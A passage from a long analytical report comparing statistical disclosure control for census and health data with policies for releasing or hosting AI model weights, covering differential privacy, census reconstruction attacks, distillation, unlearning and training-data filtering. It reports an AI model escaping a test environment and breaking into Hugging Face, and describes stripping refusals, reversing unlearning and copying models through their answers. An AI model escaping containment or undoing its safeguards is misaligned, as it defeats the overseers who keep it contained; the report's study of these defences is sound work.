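Miller and colleagues based their categories on what current services allow, and they note that developers could in theory offer much more through an API. People who need to work with the weights therefore don't always need their own copy. Fine-tuning or examining a model requires a better workspace than current services provide, but testing how fast it runs on a new phone requires putting it on the phone.

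We can't tell from these counts what share of all AI research needs weights, because Miller and colleagues searched for papers that named particular models. Most of the open models they studied were also fairly small, at 7 to 70 billion parameters. Someone developing a new compression method can often test it on a small public model instead of Heron, the attack-writing model from the earlier example. Keeping Heron on a server would mainly affect people who need to study Heron itself, such as safety researchers who want to know why it writes some attacks and refuses to write others.

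### Inspecting and fine-tuning a hosted model

Some services already let people do part of this work without downloading a model. Several developers let customers upload training examples, fine-tune a model on them and keep the new version on the developer's servers. Miller and colleagues found that such services generally did not allow customised training methods or a detailed look inside the model. Tinker, which Thinking Machines Lab introduced in 2025, gives researchers more freedom by letting them write their own training procedure, which the company runs on its machines.

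*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents a service for inspecting models. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. The service runs the code and sends back the values they asked for. This is close to remote execution in statistics, and it resembles OpenSAFELY, a British health data platform that Rocher recommends because it sends researchers' code to the data.

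Tinker and NDIF were both built around models whose weights are already public, so they mainly save researchers the cost of hardware. Neither has shown that a host can give people this much freedom with a secret model and still keep it secret. That would require controls on what leaves the system, which UK Biobank lacked.

Controlling what leaves a secure setting may be easier for weights than for records. After the breach, UK Biobank's first idea was a strict limit on the size of exported files, as Collins told participants in April. Size is a poor way to tell research results from stolen records, because a genetic study's figures for ten million points in the genome can be a larger file than a short table of every volunteer's diagnoses. The weights of a large model, however, are far bigger than almost any result. At a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief would need more than four years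 to remove Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. Compressing the model first, as QuantTrio did, might cut this to between two and three years. A size limit would not stop distillation, though, because the answers used to train another model can look like ordinary results.

An isolated workspace would also allow experiments that are too risky through an API. A vetted researcher could remove Heron's refusals, study the modified model and leave it inside. The workspace would have no internet connection, so the model could attack only the practice machines there.

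The researcher would still depend on the host. Someone investigating whether the developer had exaggerated Heron's safety would be working on the developer's machines, where the developer could read the logs and end the project. A statistical office usually has much less at stake in the results of an epilepsy study. A university or public institute could run the workspace instead, but it would then have to protect its own copy of the weights.

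### The developer as part of the setting

Hosting a model lets people use it without receiving the weights, but the weights can still be stolen from the developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to do this, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. Its recommendations include keeping fewer copies and giving fewer people access to them. In the UK Biobank thefts, the thieves apparently needed only a registered colleague's account, which suggests why the number of people with access matters. A developer has the same weakness wherever an employee's account can copy the whole model.

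Hosting Heron avoids the extra risk of a leak from 40 recipients. But it offers little protection against a government's hackers if the developer's security is only good enough to stop ordinary criminals.

Unlike a census file, a model can itself threaten the secure setting. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July had first escaped from a test environment. A workspace for a model like Heron therefore has to contain the model as well as control the researchers, and a connection left open for convenience could defeat both purposes.

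UK Biobank could not reopen its platform just by declaring it secure, because the bodies that supply its health records could withhold them until they were satisfied. An AI developer makes its own weights, so no supplier can put similar pressure on it. That pressure would have to come from customers, insurers or the law.

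## Checking outputs and answering queries

At most secure facilities, trained staff examine each table, graph or equation before it leaves, to check whether a result about a group also reveals a fact about one of its members. Statisticians call this output checking. UK Biobank's platform let researchers take out files that nobody had examined. A developer that filters a hosted model's answers does a similar job, but much faster. Staff and developers can both judge every output correctly on its own and still fail to stop someone who combines the outputs.

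### What a checker looks for

The most common rule sets a minimum number of people behind every figure. Suppose a researcher on the epilepsy study submits a table of birthplace by illness for Teresa Rojas's district, and the cell for Chilean-born residents with epilepsy contains one person. A neighbour who knows that Rojas is the only Chilean there would learn that she has epilepsy. If the facility's minimum is 10, the researcher has to merge Chile with other countries or leave the cell blank.

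A figure can pass that test and still expose somebody. Suppose 12 veterinary practices have a combined turnover of 960,000. The largest takes in 800,000, the second largest 150,000 and the other ten 1,000 each. The owner of the second largest can subtract 150,000 from the published total and estimate the largest practice's turnover at 810,000, which is only 1.25% too high. Dominance rules are meant to catch such cases. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. One requires the few largest contributors to make up less than a set share of the total. The other requires the small contributions combined to reach a set percentage of the largest one, so that subtraction gives a less accurate estimate.

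Regressions need checking too. A regression with 12 coefficients, fitted to 12 people, can reproduce each person's income exactly, so publishing it is much the same as publishing the incomes. Facilities typically want at least 10 more people than coefficients.

Researchers use too many statistics for anyone to write a separate rule for each, so Preen and colleagues rely on a scheme of 14 groups, each made up of statistics with the same risks and remedies. Pie charts and histograms, for example, belong with frequency tables. Highest and lowest values are unsafe because each belongs to a particular person, while correlation coefficients carry no real risk.

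### Fixed rules and trained judgement

A facility can apply these tests as rules without exceptions, but that works badly, as empty cells show. A zero may reveal an upper limit on the income of everyone in a group, as it did with Rojas. Another zero may show only that no one born without a certain organ had cancer of that organ, which discloses nothing. A ban on zeros would block the harmless table along with the revealing one, while a rule permitting zeros would release both.

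In principles-based checking, the tests are only a starting point. A researcher who wants an exception has to show that the output is important, that it reveals nothing confidential and that the case is unusual. The checker then decides. Both need training, and the work is slow. Preen and colleagues quote a British review that found a shortage of checkers was holding back the growth of secure facilities.

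Their own software, SACRO, automates the routine part. The researcher types an ordinary command with "acro" in front of it, and the software produces the table, runs the tests and marks the result as a pass, a fail or a case for review. The researcher can let it blank out or round the risky cells, or leave them as they are and argue for an exception. A pass means only that the output has met the minimum tests, and a person still makes the decision.

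DataSHIELD, another system, works without a human checker. It never shows researchers the records and accepts only a restricted set of commands. However, some of its fixed rules differ from normal practice; for example, it allows maximum and minimum values and does not hide cells with a count of zero.

### Two harmless tables

Suppose the epilepsy study reports that 31 people in the district have epilepsy and earn 30,000 on average. A year later, a migration study reports that 30 people in the district have epilepsy and were born outside Chile, and that their average income is 29,733. Each result describes at least 30 people and passes all the tests above.

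Subtracting one count from the other shows that exactly one Chilean-born resident has epilepsy. The averages reveal that person's income:

31 × 30,000 − 30 × 29,733 = 38,010

Rojas earns 38,000, and the difference of 10 comes from rounding. Statisticians call this method differencing.

Both checkers judged their own tables correctly. The checker of the migration study would have had to compare its results with everything released earlier to prevent the disclosure. A set of 1,000 tables contains 499,500 pairs, and an intruder can also combine three or more tables, including some from other facilities. SACRO does not yet check for differencing. Preen and colleagues explain that it tests each output when the researcher creates it, and that finding the right earlier outputs to compare it with is much harder. Facilities' policies on differencing are also often unclear.

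### How many answers give away a file

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) that this weakness is general. They considered a file that holds a 0 or 1 for each of n people, such as 1 if the person has epilepsy and 0 if not. An attacker may name any group and ask how many 1s it contains. The office answers each question with an error of at most E.

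Suppose the attacker asks about every possible group and then searches for a file that fits all the answers to within E. At least one exists, because the true file fits. In the group of people who do not have epilepsy, the true count of cases is zero, so the office's answer is at most E, and a file that fits this answer mislabels at most 2E of them. By the same argument, the file mislabels at most 2E of the people who do have epilepsy, so it contains at most 4E mistakes in total. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 of them right.

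Nobody could ask about every possible group in a file of 1,000 people, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that a modest number of randomly chosen groups is enough if the errors are well below the square root of n, the number of people in the file. The number of questions needed grows only a little faster than n. For a file of a million people the square root is 1,000, so answers accurate to within a few dozen people offer little protection once there are enough of them. The office has to give fewer answers or less accurate ones.

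### A limit on what one record can change

In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith defined a way to measure this trade-off, which became known as differential privacy. A publishing procedure M, which adds random noise to its results, satisfies the definition if

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S]

for every pair of files D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including Rojas's record can make any published result at most 10.5% more likely than it would have been without her. This holds whatever the neighbour already knows and whatever other files appear later. The definition still permits inferential disclosure, such as a guess at Rojas's income from what rural vets generally earn.

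For a count, the office can meet the definition by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. With ε at 0.1, each of the two epilepsy counts would be off by about 10 people on average. The difference between them, whose true value is 1, would be off by about 15, so the neighbour would learn almost nothing from the subtraction.

An intruder might repeat a question to average out the noise. If the office added fresh noise to the same count 1,000 times, the average of the answers would usually fall within 0.5 of the true count. The definition accounts for this by adding losses, so two releases with losses ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. The office draws the noise separately for each release, so the two limits multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ equals e^(ε₁ + ε₂). A thousand answers with a loss of 0.1 each could therefore have a total loss of 100, which provides no protection.

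An office that uses differential privacy sets a limit on total privacy loss in advance, called its privacy budget, and stops answering queries when it reaches that limit. A budget of 1 allows ten counts with an average error of 10 each, or a hundred counts with an average error of 100 each. The office no longer has to search half a million pairs of tables for a dangerous combination, because the budget limits the privacy loss from any combination of answers.

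### The 2010 census, rebuilt from its tables

The US Census Bureau ran the best-known test of Dinur and Nissim's result on its own data. It had released more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single blocks, the smallest census areas, some of which have only one resident. The Bureau published individual records only for areas with at least 100,000 people, but it set no minimum population for tables because it assumed that combining people into totals protected them. It had also exchanged some households' records between places before compiling the tables, a method called swapping.

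*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) begins with a block in Yankton, South Dakota, that had one resident. One table gives the person's race as White, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. Together they form a complete record that the Census Bureau had never published. In an Alabama block with 16 residents, only one set of 16 records fits the tables, which list each combination of sex and age group, count 4 White and 12 Black residents, and break down sex and age by race.

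For the whole country, the team turned 34 sets of tables into equations and had a computer find records that satisfied them. With ages sorted into 38 groups, only one set of records fit the tables in 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An outsider could confirm this without seeing any confidential data. Leaving out two of the 34 sets of tables, both about race, lowered the number of people in such blocks to 83 million.

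These records had no names, so the team matched them by block, sex and age to lists of named people, then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred for each person against the real census answers. One list came from commercial data bought around 2010, and only 37% of its entries agreed with the census on the person's block, sex and age group. The other came from the census itself and represented an attacker with excellent information. The team paid most attention to people who were unique in their block by sex and age and whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most neighbours. The inference was right for 95% of the 3.4 million such people in the fully reconstructed blocks.

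### The dispute over the attack

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022) that the Bureau's experiment had no control group. They generated people at random and found that many matched a real person, because any sizeable census block is likely to contain someone of any common age and sex. In their view, most of the matches the Bureau reported were also due to chance.

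Abowd and colleagues answer that the simulation counted matches too generously. If a block has one woman aged 40 to 44 and the random file has five, the simulation could match all five to her, while the Bureau's method allows only one match. They also point to residents whose race is not the most common one on their block. Guessing the block's most common race would be wrong for every one of them, so that kind of guessing cannot explain the 95%. The second answer is more convincing because it compares the attack with a guess about the same people.

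The Census Bureau had said that an attacker with accurate outside data could identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) replied that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each gives people different identities. He and Josep Domingo-Ferrer argued in a 2023 paper that reconstruction is hard and differs from reidentification.

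A huge number of reconstructions can still be almost identical. If each of 1,000 blocks has two possible versions that differ only in the race of two residents, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions of the whole area, and all of them match for nearly everybody. The Bureau's team therefore calculated how much two solutions could differ. Across the country, at most 20.1% of records could differ, and only in race or ethnicity, provided ages were grouped. That answers Muralidhar's objection for the 97 million people whose records have a single solution, though less fully for the rest.

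A later critique, *Escalation of Commitment* (2024), accepts that simple arithmetic on a few published tables can reconstruct most blocks. It suggests that the Bureau turned to grouped ages because exact ages were too hard to recover. It mainly argues that vulnerable people were still protected because the Bureau had swapped records before producing the tables. But Abowd and colleagues had checked their inferences against the unswapped answers and were right 95% of the time, so swapping can have done little to protect the people they studied.

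The Bureau has the stronger case that its tables revealed the underlying records. How much harm a real attacker could have done is less certain. The attacker would have needed good outside data, could not have looked up the true answers, and would have learned people's race and ethnicity. The team says the same method could reveal more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted, but did not test this.

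For 2020 the Bureau adopted a system based on differential privacy. Abowd and colleagues found that the alternatives, such as more swapping, either failed to stop the attack or too badly distorted the figures that states use to draw voting districts. The Bureau's budget for those figures was 19.61, under a slightly relaxed version of the definition. Since e^19.61 is more than 300 million, the inequality guarantees very little by itself. The team's own attack failed against the new system, which is better evidence that it protects people.

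### Many requests to one model

A filter that judges each request to a hosted model separately is in the same position as the checker who approved the migration study. Somebody planning serious harm can divide the work into ordinary-looking questions, spread them over several weeks or accounts, and combine the answers, none of which needs to break a rule.

A statistical office cannot tell who is comparing its published tables, but a developer can keep a history of requests, look for accounts that share a payment method or follow the same pattern, and stop answering them. This means storing and analysing what honest customers ask, and some of them want a private copy of a model to avoid that. A pattern is also hard to recognise if the user splits the work between two developers, since neither sees the other's records.

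### Copying a model through its answers

The closest counterpart to reconstructing a census file is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In both cases the attacker uses only answers that the holder was willing to give, but reconstruction recovers the original records, while distillation produces new weights that behave similarly. Attackers can sometimes recover original weights too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20. That was only one of each model's many layers, and a rival who wants a model's abilities doesn't need its exact weights.

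Experiments published in January 2025 show how well distillation can work. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its R1 model. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47%. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues raised another 32-billion-parameter model's score on the same contest from about 27% to 50%, using only 1,000 examples with worked reasoning from a Google model. These percentages are rough because the contest had 30 problems. The smaller model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the examples may mostly have taught it to use what it knew.

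DeepSeek was copying its own model, but developers of closed models say that rivals copy theirs without permission. In the same month, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but it did not publish that evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

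That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy customer could easily reach that number, so a per-account limit would probably have missed most of the accounts. According to Anthropic, individual requests could look harmless, but coordinated accounts exposed the campaigns by repeatedly sending similar requests aimed at the same abilities. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers.

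The figures come from a competitor of the companies it accuses, and they count the exchanges but don't measure how much the copied answers improved any model. Even so, the laboratory results make it plausible that 150,000 well-chosen exchanges would be useful. Developers can make copying harder by closing accounts or by showing users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Like a broader age band in a census table, a summary withholds detail. This gives the copier less to learn from, but it also makes it harder for an honest customer to check the model's work.

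### Why abilities have no privacy budget

Nobody knows how to define a number like ε for a hosted model, but having one would help developers. The developer of Heron, the attack-writing model from the earlier example, could then promise that no customer would gain more than a stated amount of Heron's ability to break into computers, and could stop answering queries once that amount was reached.

Differential privacy begins by comparing two files that differ in one record. A model's ability has no matching comparison, because it depends on many of the weights at once and cannot be removed like a row from a table.

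The addition rule fails as well. Half of a set of instructions may be useless without the other half. If either half alone adds nothing to an attacker's chance of success and the two together add 30 percentage points, the separate amounts sum to zero, and the budget would count none of the danger. In other cases one answer repeats another, and adding them exaggerates the gain. The limit set by ε holds whatever the intruder already knows, but the value of an answer depends on who receives it. An expert may need only one missing step, while a beginner could read a hundred answers and still fail.

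Noise is also less useful, because less accurate descriptions of software flaws would hamper a hospital trying to repair them as much as a thief trying to exploit them. Since customers can share what they learn, a strict budget would have to cover all of them together, and ordinary use would soon exhaust it.

A developer could train a smaller model on 10,000 of Heron's answers, then on 100,000 and a million, and record how many attack tasks each copy completes. The results would help the developer decide how many similar requests should trigger an investigation. But they would hold only for that smaller model and training method, and someone with a better method might need a tenth as many answers.

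Developers can apply differential privacy while training a model to limit how much the weights reveal about any one person in the training data. This does not limit what the model can do, but it is useful when the risk is to people in the data.

### When the weights are the output

Statistical disclosure control and decisions about releasing AI model weights overlap when a researcher trains a model on patients' records in a secure health-data facility and asks to take the model away. The facility's staff then have to decide whether to release the weights, as they would with any other output, such as a table.

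Checkers' usual methods do not work on trained machine learning models. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a public summary of an eight-month British project, explains that even simple models are too complex for a checker to read and that nobody can tell whether a model is safe by looking at it. A researcher might include patients' data in the model by mistake or hide it there on purpose. Some facilities had refused to allow such models because they did not know how to handle them.

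The project concentrated on membership inference, an attack in which someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Success can be harmful in itself if everyone in the data has the same embarrassing illness. It is also a step towards attribute inference, in which the attacker works out a further fact about that person. Attackers who know how the researcher set up the model have a much better chance than those who can only query it.

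GRAIMATTER therefore describes two ways to share a model. The facility can check the model and release it, much like releasing weights, or keep the model and answer queries, much like offering an API. Keeping the model rules out attacks that need information about its internals and lets the facility watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a long run of nearly identical queries. The full report, *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (Jefferson, Liley and colleagues, 2022), presents its recommendations as a draft for facilities to test in practice.

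Researchers on the project then built software for the checks. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) presents this software, SACRO-ML, which begins its checks before training. A decision tree, for example, sorts people into groups by a series of questions, and the default setting allows a final group of one person, which is equivalent to a table cell with a count of 1. SACRO-ML warns the researcher when such settings fall outside limits that the facility has chosen.

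SACRO-ML attacks the model after training. One test hides a fact in each record, such as whether the person has epilepsy, and tries to recover it from the model's behaviour. Suppose it succeeds for 30% of the people whose records trained the model and for 20% of similar people whose records did not. The 20% reflects general patterns that any useful model would learn. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5, which means the model reveals extra information about the people in its training data. Any ratio above 1 counts as a leak. Smith and colleagues also simulate an attacker with more information than a real one is likely to have, because a facility cannot know what methods people will use on a model after it leaves the facility.

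GRAIMATTER found that safe limits for these tests vary with the data and the type of model, so an expert has to interpret several tests together. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* likewise describes checking such models as specialist work. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* argues that if someone can recover training data from a model, data protection law may treat the model as personal data. A hospital that received a copy would then have legal duties towards the patients whose records were used to train the model.

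A model could pass the tests and still be unsafe in the sense that matters for Heron, because the tests measure what the weights reveal about patients, not what a stranger could do with the weights. However, GRAIMATTER suggests using the release check to confirm that the intended use matches the one originally approved. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, by Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, extends the controls to the whole project, starting with its design.

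### The Foresight model

Foresight, the largest British case so far, predicts a patient's next medical events from earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers trained it in a secure facility on the records of about 57 million people, which contain more than 10 billion events such as diagnoses and hospital admissions. The records have no names, and they and the model stay inside the facility. Amazon and Databricks supply the computing but cannot see the data, the model or its outputs.

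NHS England has reason not to release the model. ZME Science quotes Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, as saying that with such rich data it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified. The article also notes that once a model like this has learned from a person's record, nobody can remove that record.

Keeping the weights inside did not prevent a dispute. In June 2025, Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns* reported that two doctors' organisations said they had not known that family doctors' records, collected for research on Covid-19, were being used to train an AI model. NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer investigated. The doctors questioned whether the training was a proper use of the records, and no test of the finished model could have answered that.

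The campaign group medConfidential later said, in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), that the researchers had not asked for any results to be checked and released before the pause, and asked what their public claims of success were based on. It argued that only findings should ever leave such a facility. Other people can read, compare and challenge a statement that a drug helps certain patients, but a file of several gigabytes may contain patients' data that nobody can find.

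That would suit a study of which treatments work, but not a model meant to warn doctors about individual patients, because a doctor needs the model's prediction for the patient being treated. NHS England could keep such a model on its own servers and let hospitals send it queries, but NHS England would then have to watch for anyone using many queries to find out whose records were used to train it.

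## Changing what is released, and what fine-tuning undoes

Vetting, secure facilities and output checks do not change the confidential records, and they cannot protect a file that anyone can download. A statistical office that wants to publish such a file has to change the records first. AI developers have begun to alter models in comparable ways before releasing them. Whether these changes are useful depends on what a recipient can do to reverse them.

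### Ways to treat a file

| Treatment | What the office does | Effect on Teresa Rojas's row |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Publishes a random share of the records | In a 2% sample, her row is probably missing |
| Coarser categories | Merges neighbouring values | "52" becomes "50 to 59" and "vet" becomes "animal health" |
| Suppression | Blanks out particular values | Her birthplace disappears |
| Swapping | Exchanges values between similar records | Her row may appear in another district |
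| Noise | Adds a random amount to each number | Her income of 38,000 might appear as 43,000 |
| Synthetic records | Fits a statistical model to the file and generates artificial people from it | No row is hers, though one may resemble it |

Top coding applies coarser categories to extreme values. If every income above 100,000 becomes "100,000 or more", the district's one rich surgeon no longer stands out. Even synthetic records can reproduce real people if the statistical model that generates them fits the original file too closely.

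*Anonymization Methods*, part of a World Bank guide, separates treatments that alter values from those that only withhold detail. Coarser categories and suppression leave everything remaining in the file true, while noise and swapping make some of it false. A researcher for whom ten-year age bands are too coarse may still manage well with ages that are each wrong by a year or two.

### Two treatments on six people

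Suppose a file has records on six people, and the neighbour knows Rojas's age and job. The office could use coarser categories or add noise to the incomes. The letters in the table are for reference and would not appear in the file.

| Person | Original record | With coarser categories | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rojas | 52, vet, 38,000 | 50–59, animal health, 38,000 | 52, vet, 43,000 |
| B | 58, farrier, 30,000 | 50–59, animal health, 30,000 | 58, farrier, 28,000 |
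| C | 55, veterinary nurse, 25,000 | 50–59, animal health, 25,000 | 55, veterinary nurse, 28,000 |
| D | 34, teacher, 36,000 | 30–39, education, 36,000 | 34, teacher, 30,000 |
| E | 37, lecturer, 44,000 | 30–39, education, 44,000 | 37, lecturer, 45,000 |
| F | 31, teaching assistant, 19,000 | 30–39, education, 19,000 | 31, teaching assistant, 21,000 |

With coarser categories, three rows fit what the neighbour knows, so a guess has a one in three chance of being right. The average income in each field stays exactly correct, at 31,000 for animal health and 33,000 for education. But nobody can compare vets with veterinary nurses any more.

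With noise, the neighbour finds Rojas's row at once but reads an income that is 5,000 too high. The average for all six people moves only from 32,000 to 32,500, because some of the errors cancel. But the averages for the two fields become 33,000 and 32,000, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that animal health pays better. In a file with thousands of people in each field, the errors would largely cancel and this mistake would be unlikely.

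### The risk-utility map

Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2004), in *Database Security and Confidentiality*, compare such choices by plotting each possible release on a chart, with its disclosure risk on one axis and its usefulness on the other. *Disclosure Risk vs Data Utility*, an earlier version of the work, calls the chart an R-U confidentiality map and describes how the points trace a curve as an office adds more noise.

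The curve depends on how the office measures risk and usefulness. Suppose the neighbour has already found Rojas's row, and the office measures risk as the chance that the published income is within 2,000 of the truth. It measures usefulness by how precisely a researcher can estimate average income. If incomes have a standard deviation of σ and the noise has a standard deviation of λ, the share of the original precision that remains is

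σ² / (σ² + λ²)

With σ at 10,000 and noise that follows a bell curve, the office gets these points:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Risk | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 100% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 68% | 96% |
| 5,000 | 31% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 20% |
| Nothing published | 0% | 0% |

A usefulness of 50% means that 1,000 noisy records give as precise an average as 500 clean ones. Early increases in noise lower the risk more for each point of usefulness lost. Raising the noise from zero to 5,000 lowers the risk by 69 percentage points and usefulness by 20. Raising it from 5,000 to 20,000 lowers the risk by only 23 more points and usefulness by another 60. An office that will accept a risk of up to a third would choose 5,000.

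The map makes the drawbacks of protection hard to ignore. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) notes that many criticisms of differential privacy would apply to anything short of unrestricted access to the confidential data. A critic who shows that a treatment distorts some result still has to say which other point on the map would be better.

But the numbers depend on how the office chooses to measure risk and usefulness. A researcher studying how income varies with age would need a different measure of usefulness, and an intruder who only wants to know whether Rojas earns less than 50,000 would need a different measure of risk. Cox, Karr and Kinney (2011), in *Risk-utility paradigms for statistical disclosure limitation*, conclude that the approach is a powerful guide to thinking about the problem but not a sound basis for acting on it. One of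 their examples is transparency. If an office announces how much noise it added, researchers can allow for it in their analysis, but an intruder can read the same announcement.

### Treatments for a model

A developer worried about a dangerous ability can try to keep the model from learning it, remove it afterwards, train the model not to use it, or make it hard to recover.

| Treatment | What happens to the ability | Closest treatment of a census file |
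|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | The model never studies the material | Leaving a question off the census form |
| Unlearning | The developer tries to remove it from a trained model | Blanking out values in a finished file, if the old values still showed faintly |
| Refusal training | It stays, but the model declines requests to use it | A removable sticker over a name |
| Tamper-resistant training | The developer tries to make it costly to recover | None in ordinary use |

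Refusal training works against casual misuse of a hosted model, but someone who has the weights can remove the refusals, as in the earlier example of Heron, the attack-writing model. Unlearning aims to remove the dangerous capability itself. One method, circuit breaking, changes the numbers a model computes internally when it reads dangerous material, so that its answers on that subject become useless while its other answers stay much the same.

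Unlearning has so far been easy to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid it. A developer may therefore see a model fail every question about a subject and wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Tamper-resistant training often simulates an attacker's fine-tuning so that the model learns to withstand it. Developers of such methods often report that their protections survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the best methods last only several hundred training steps (each a small adjustment to the weights) when other researchers test them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which puts them at a poor point on the risk-utility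 map.

### Leaving knowledge out

Filtering has better evidence behind it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments. They trained one model on all the text, and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

Their full filter had two stages. The team used a language model to compile a list of suspicious terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Any training document containing at least two of these terms went to a second, smaller model, which classified it as concerning threats or ordinary biology. About 92% of the main training documents passed the first stage and needed no further check, so the whole process used less than 1% as much computing as the training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document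 flagged in the first, which was simple but discarded a lot of harmless biology.

The team then tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, where random guessing would score about 25%. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a harder format in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably decline. On a risk-utility map, the filter lowered the risk with almost no measured loss of utility.

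Next, the team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles soon undid circuit breaking, but it did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. Many companies fine-tune open models for ordinary reasons and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

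The team also tried something similar to adding noise, having a language model rewrite the biology documents with false information for use in training. They hoped this would make a model harder to teach than if it had seen nothing on the subject. It did not, and the false documents often improved the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because they made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well. Noise is a workable way to protect Rojas because random errors largely cancel when a researcher averages many records, but a model trained on false documents may still have picked up the subject's vocabulary and structure.

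Filtering seems to work for knowledge that comes from a small, recognisable set of documents. It has done much less to stop models from writing offensive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge, and that removing the worst examples therefore doesn't prevent it.

The experiment was limited to small models, much weaker than current ones, and the team tested the models' knowledge, not whether they could help somebody carry out a biological attack. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, which Casper and O'Brien also helped to write, cites a test in which filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and suggests that the details of the method matter. AISI, the British institute, ranked careful selection of training data and full-access audits as the two most important techniques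 for open weights. Several of its researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement of data selection is not independent.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

The filter's main gap is that a model can use a fact it never learned if somebody includes it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking made it harder for models to use the supplied text, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with only one. But every defence failed when the team combined further training with supplied text.

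This gap may be less serious than it sounds. Someone who already has the right paper can read it without the model, and O'Brien and colleagues think a model with a search tool would add little then. But a beginner may not know which paper to look for, or may not understand it. A model that lacks the knowledge might also search badly, since human experts search their own fields better than beginners do. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models.

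For a hosted model, the same gap can be an advantage. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could offer everyone a model without the sensitive knowledge and give trusted users a version connected to a library that contains it. A vaccine researcher, for example, could use the library after passing a check.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking skills are harder to filter out than knowledge of biology, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro, introduced in October 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot trained it further. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error. Before releasing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

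Moonshot then compared two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux operating system. Each version had three attempts to turn a flaw into a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of these two versions and two other models:

| Model | Attack tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
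| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% |

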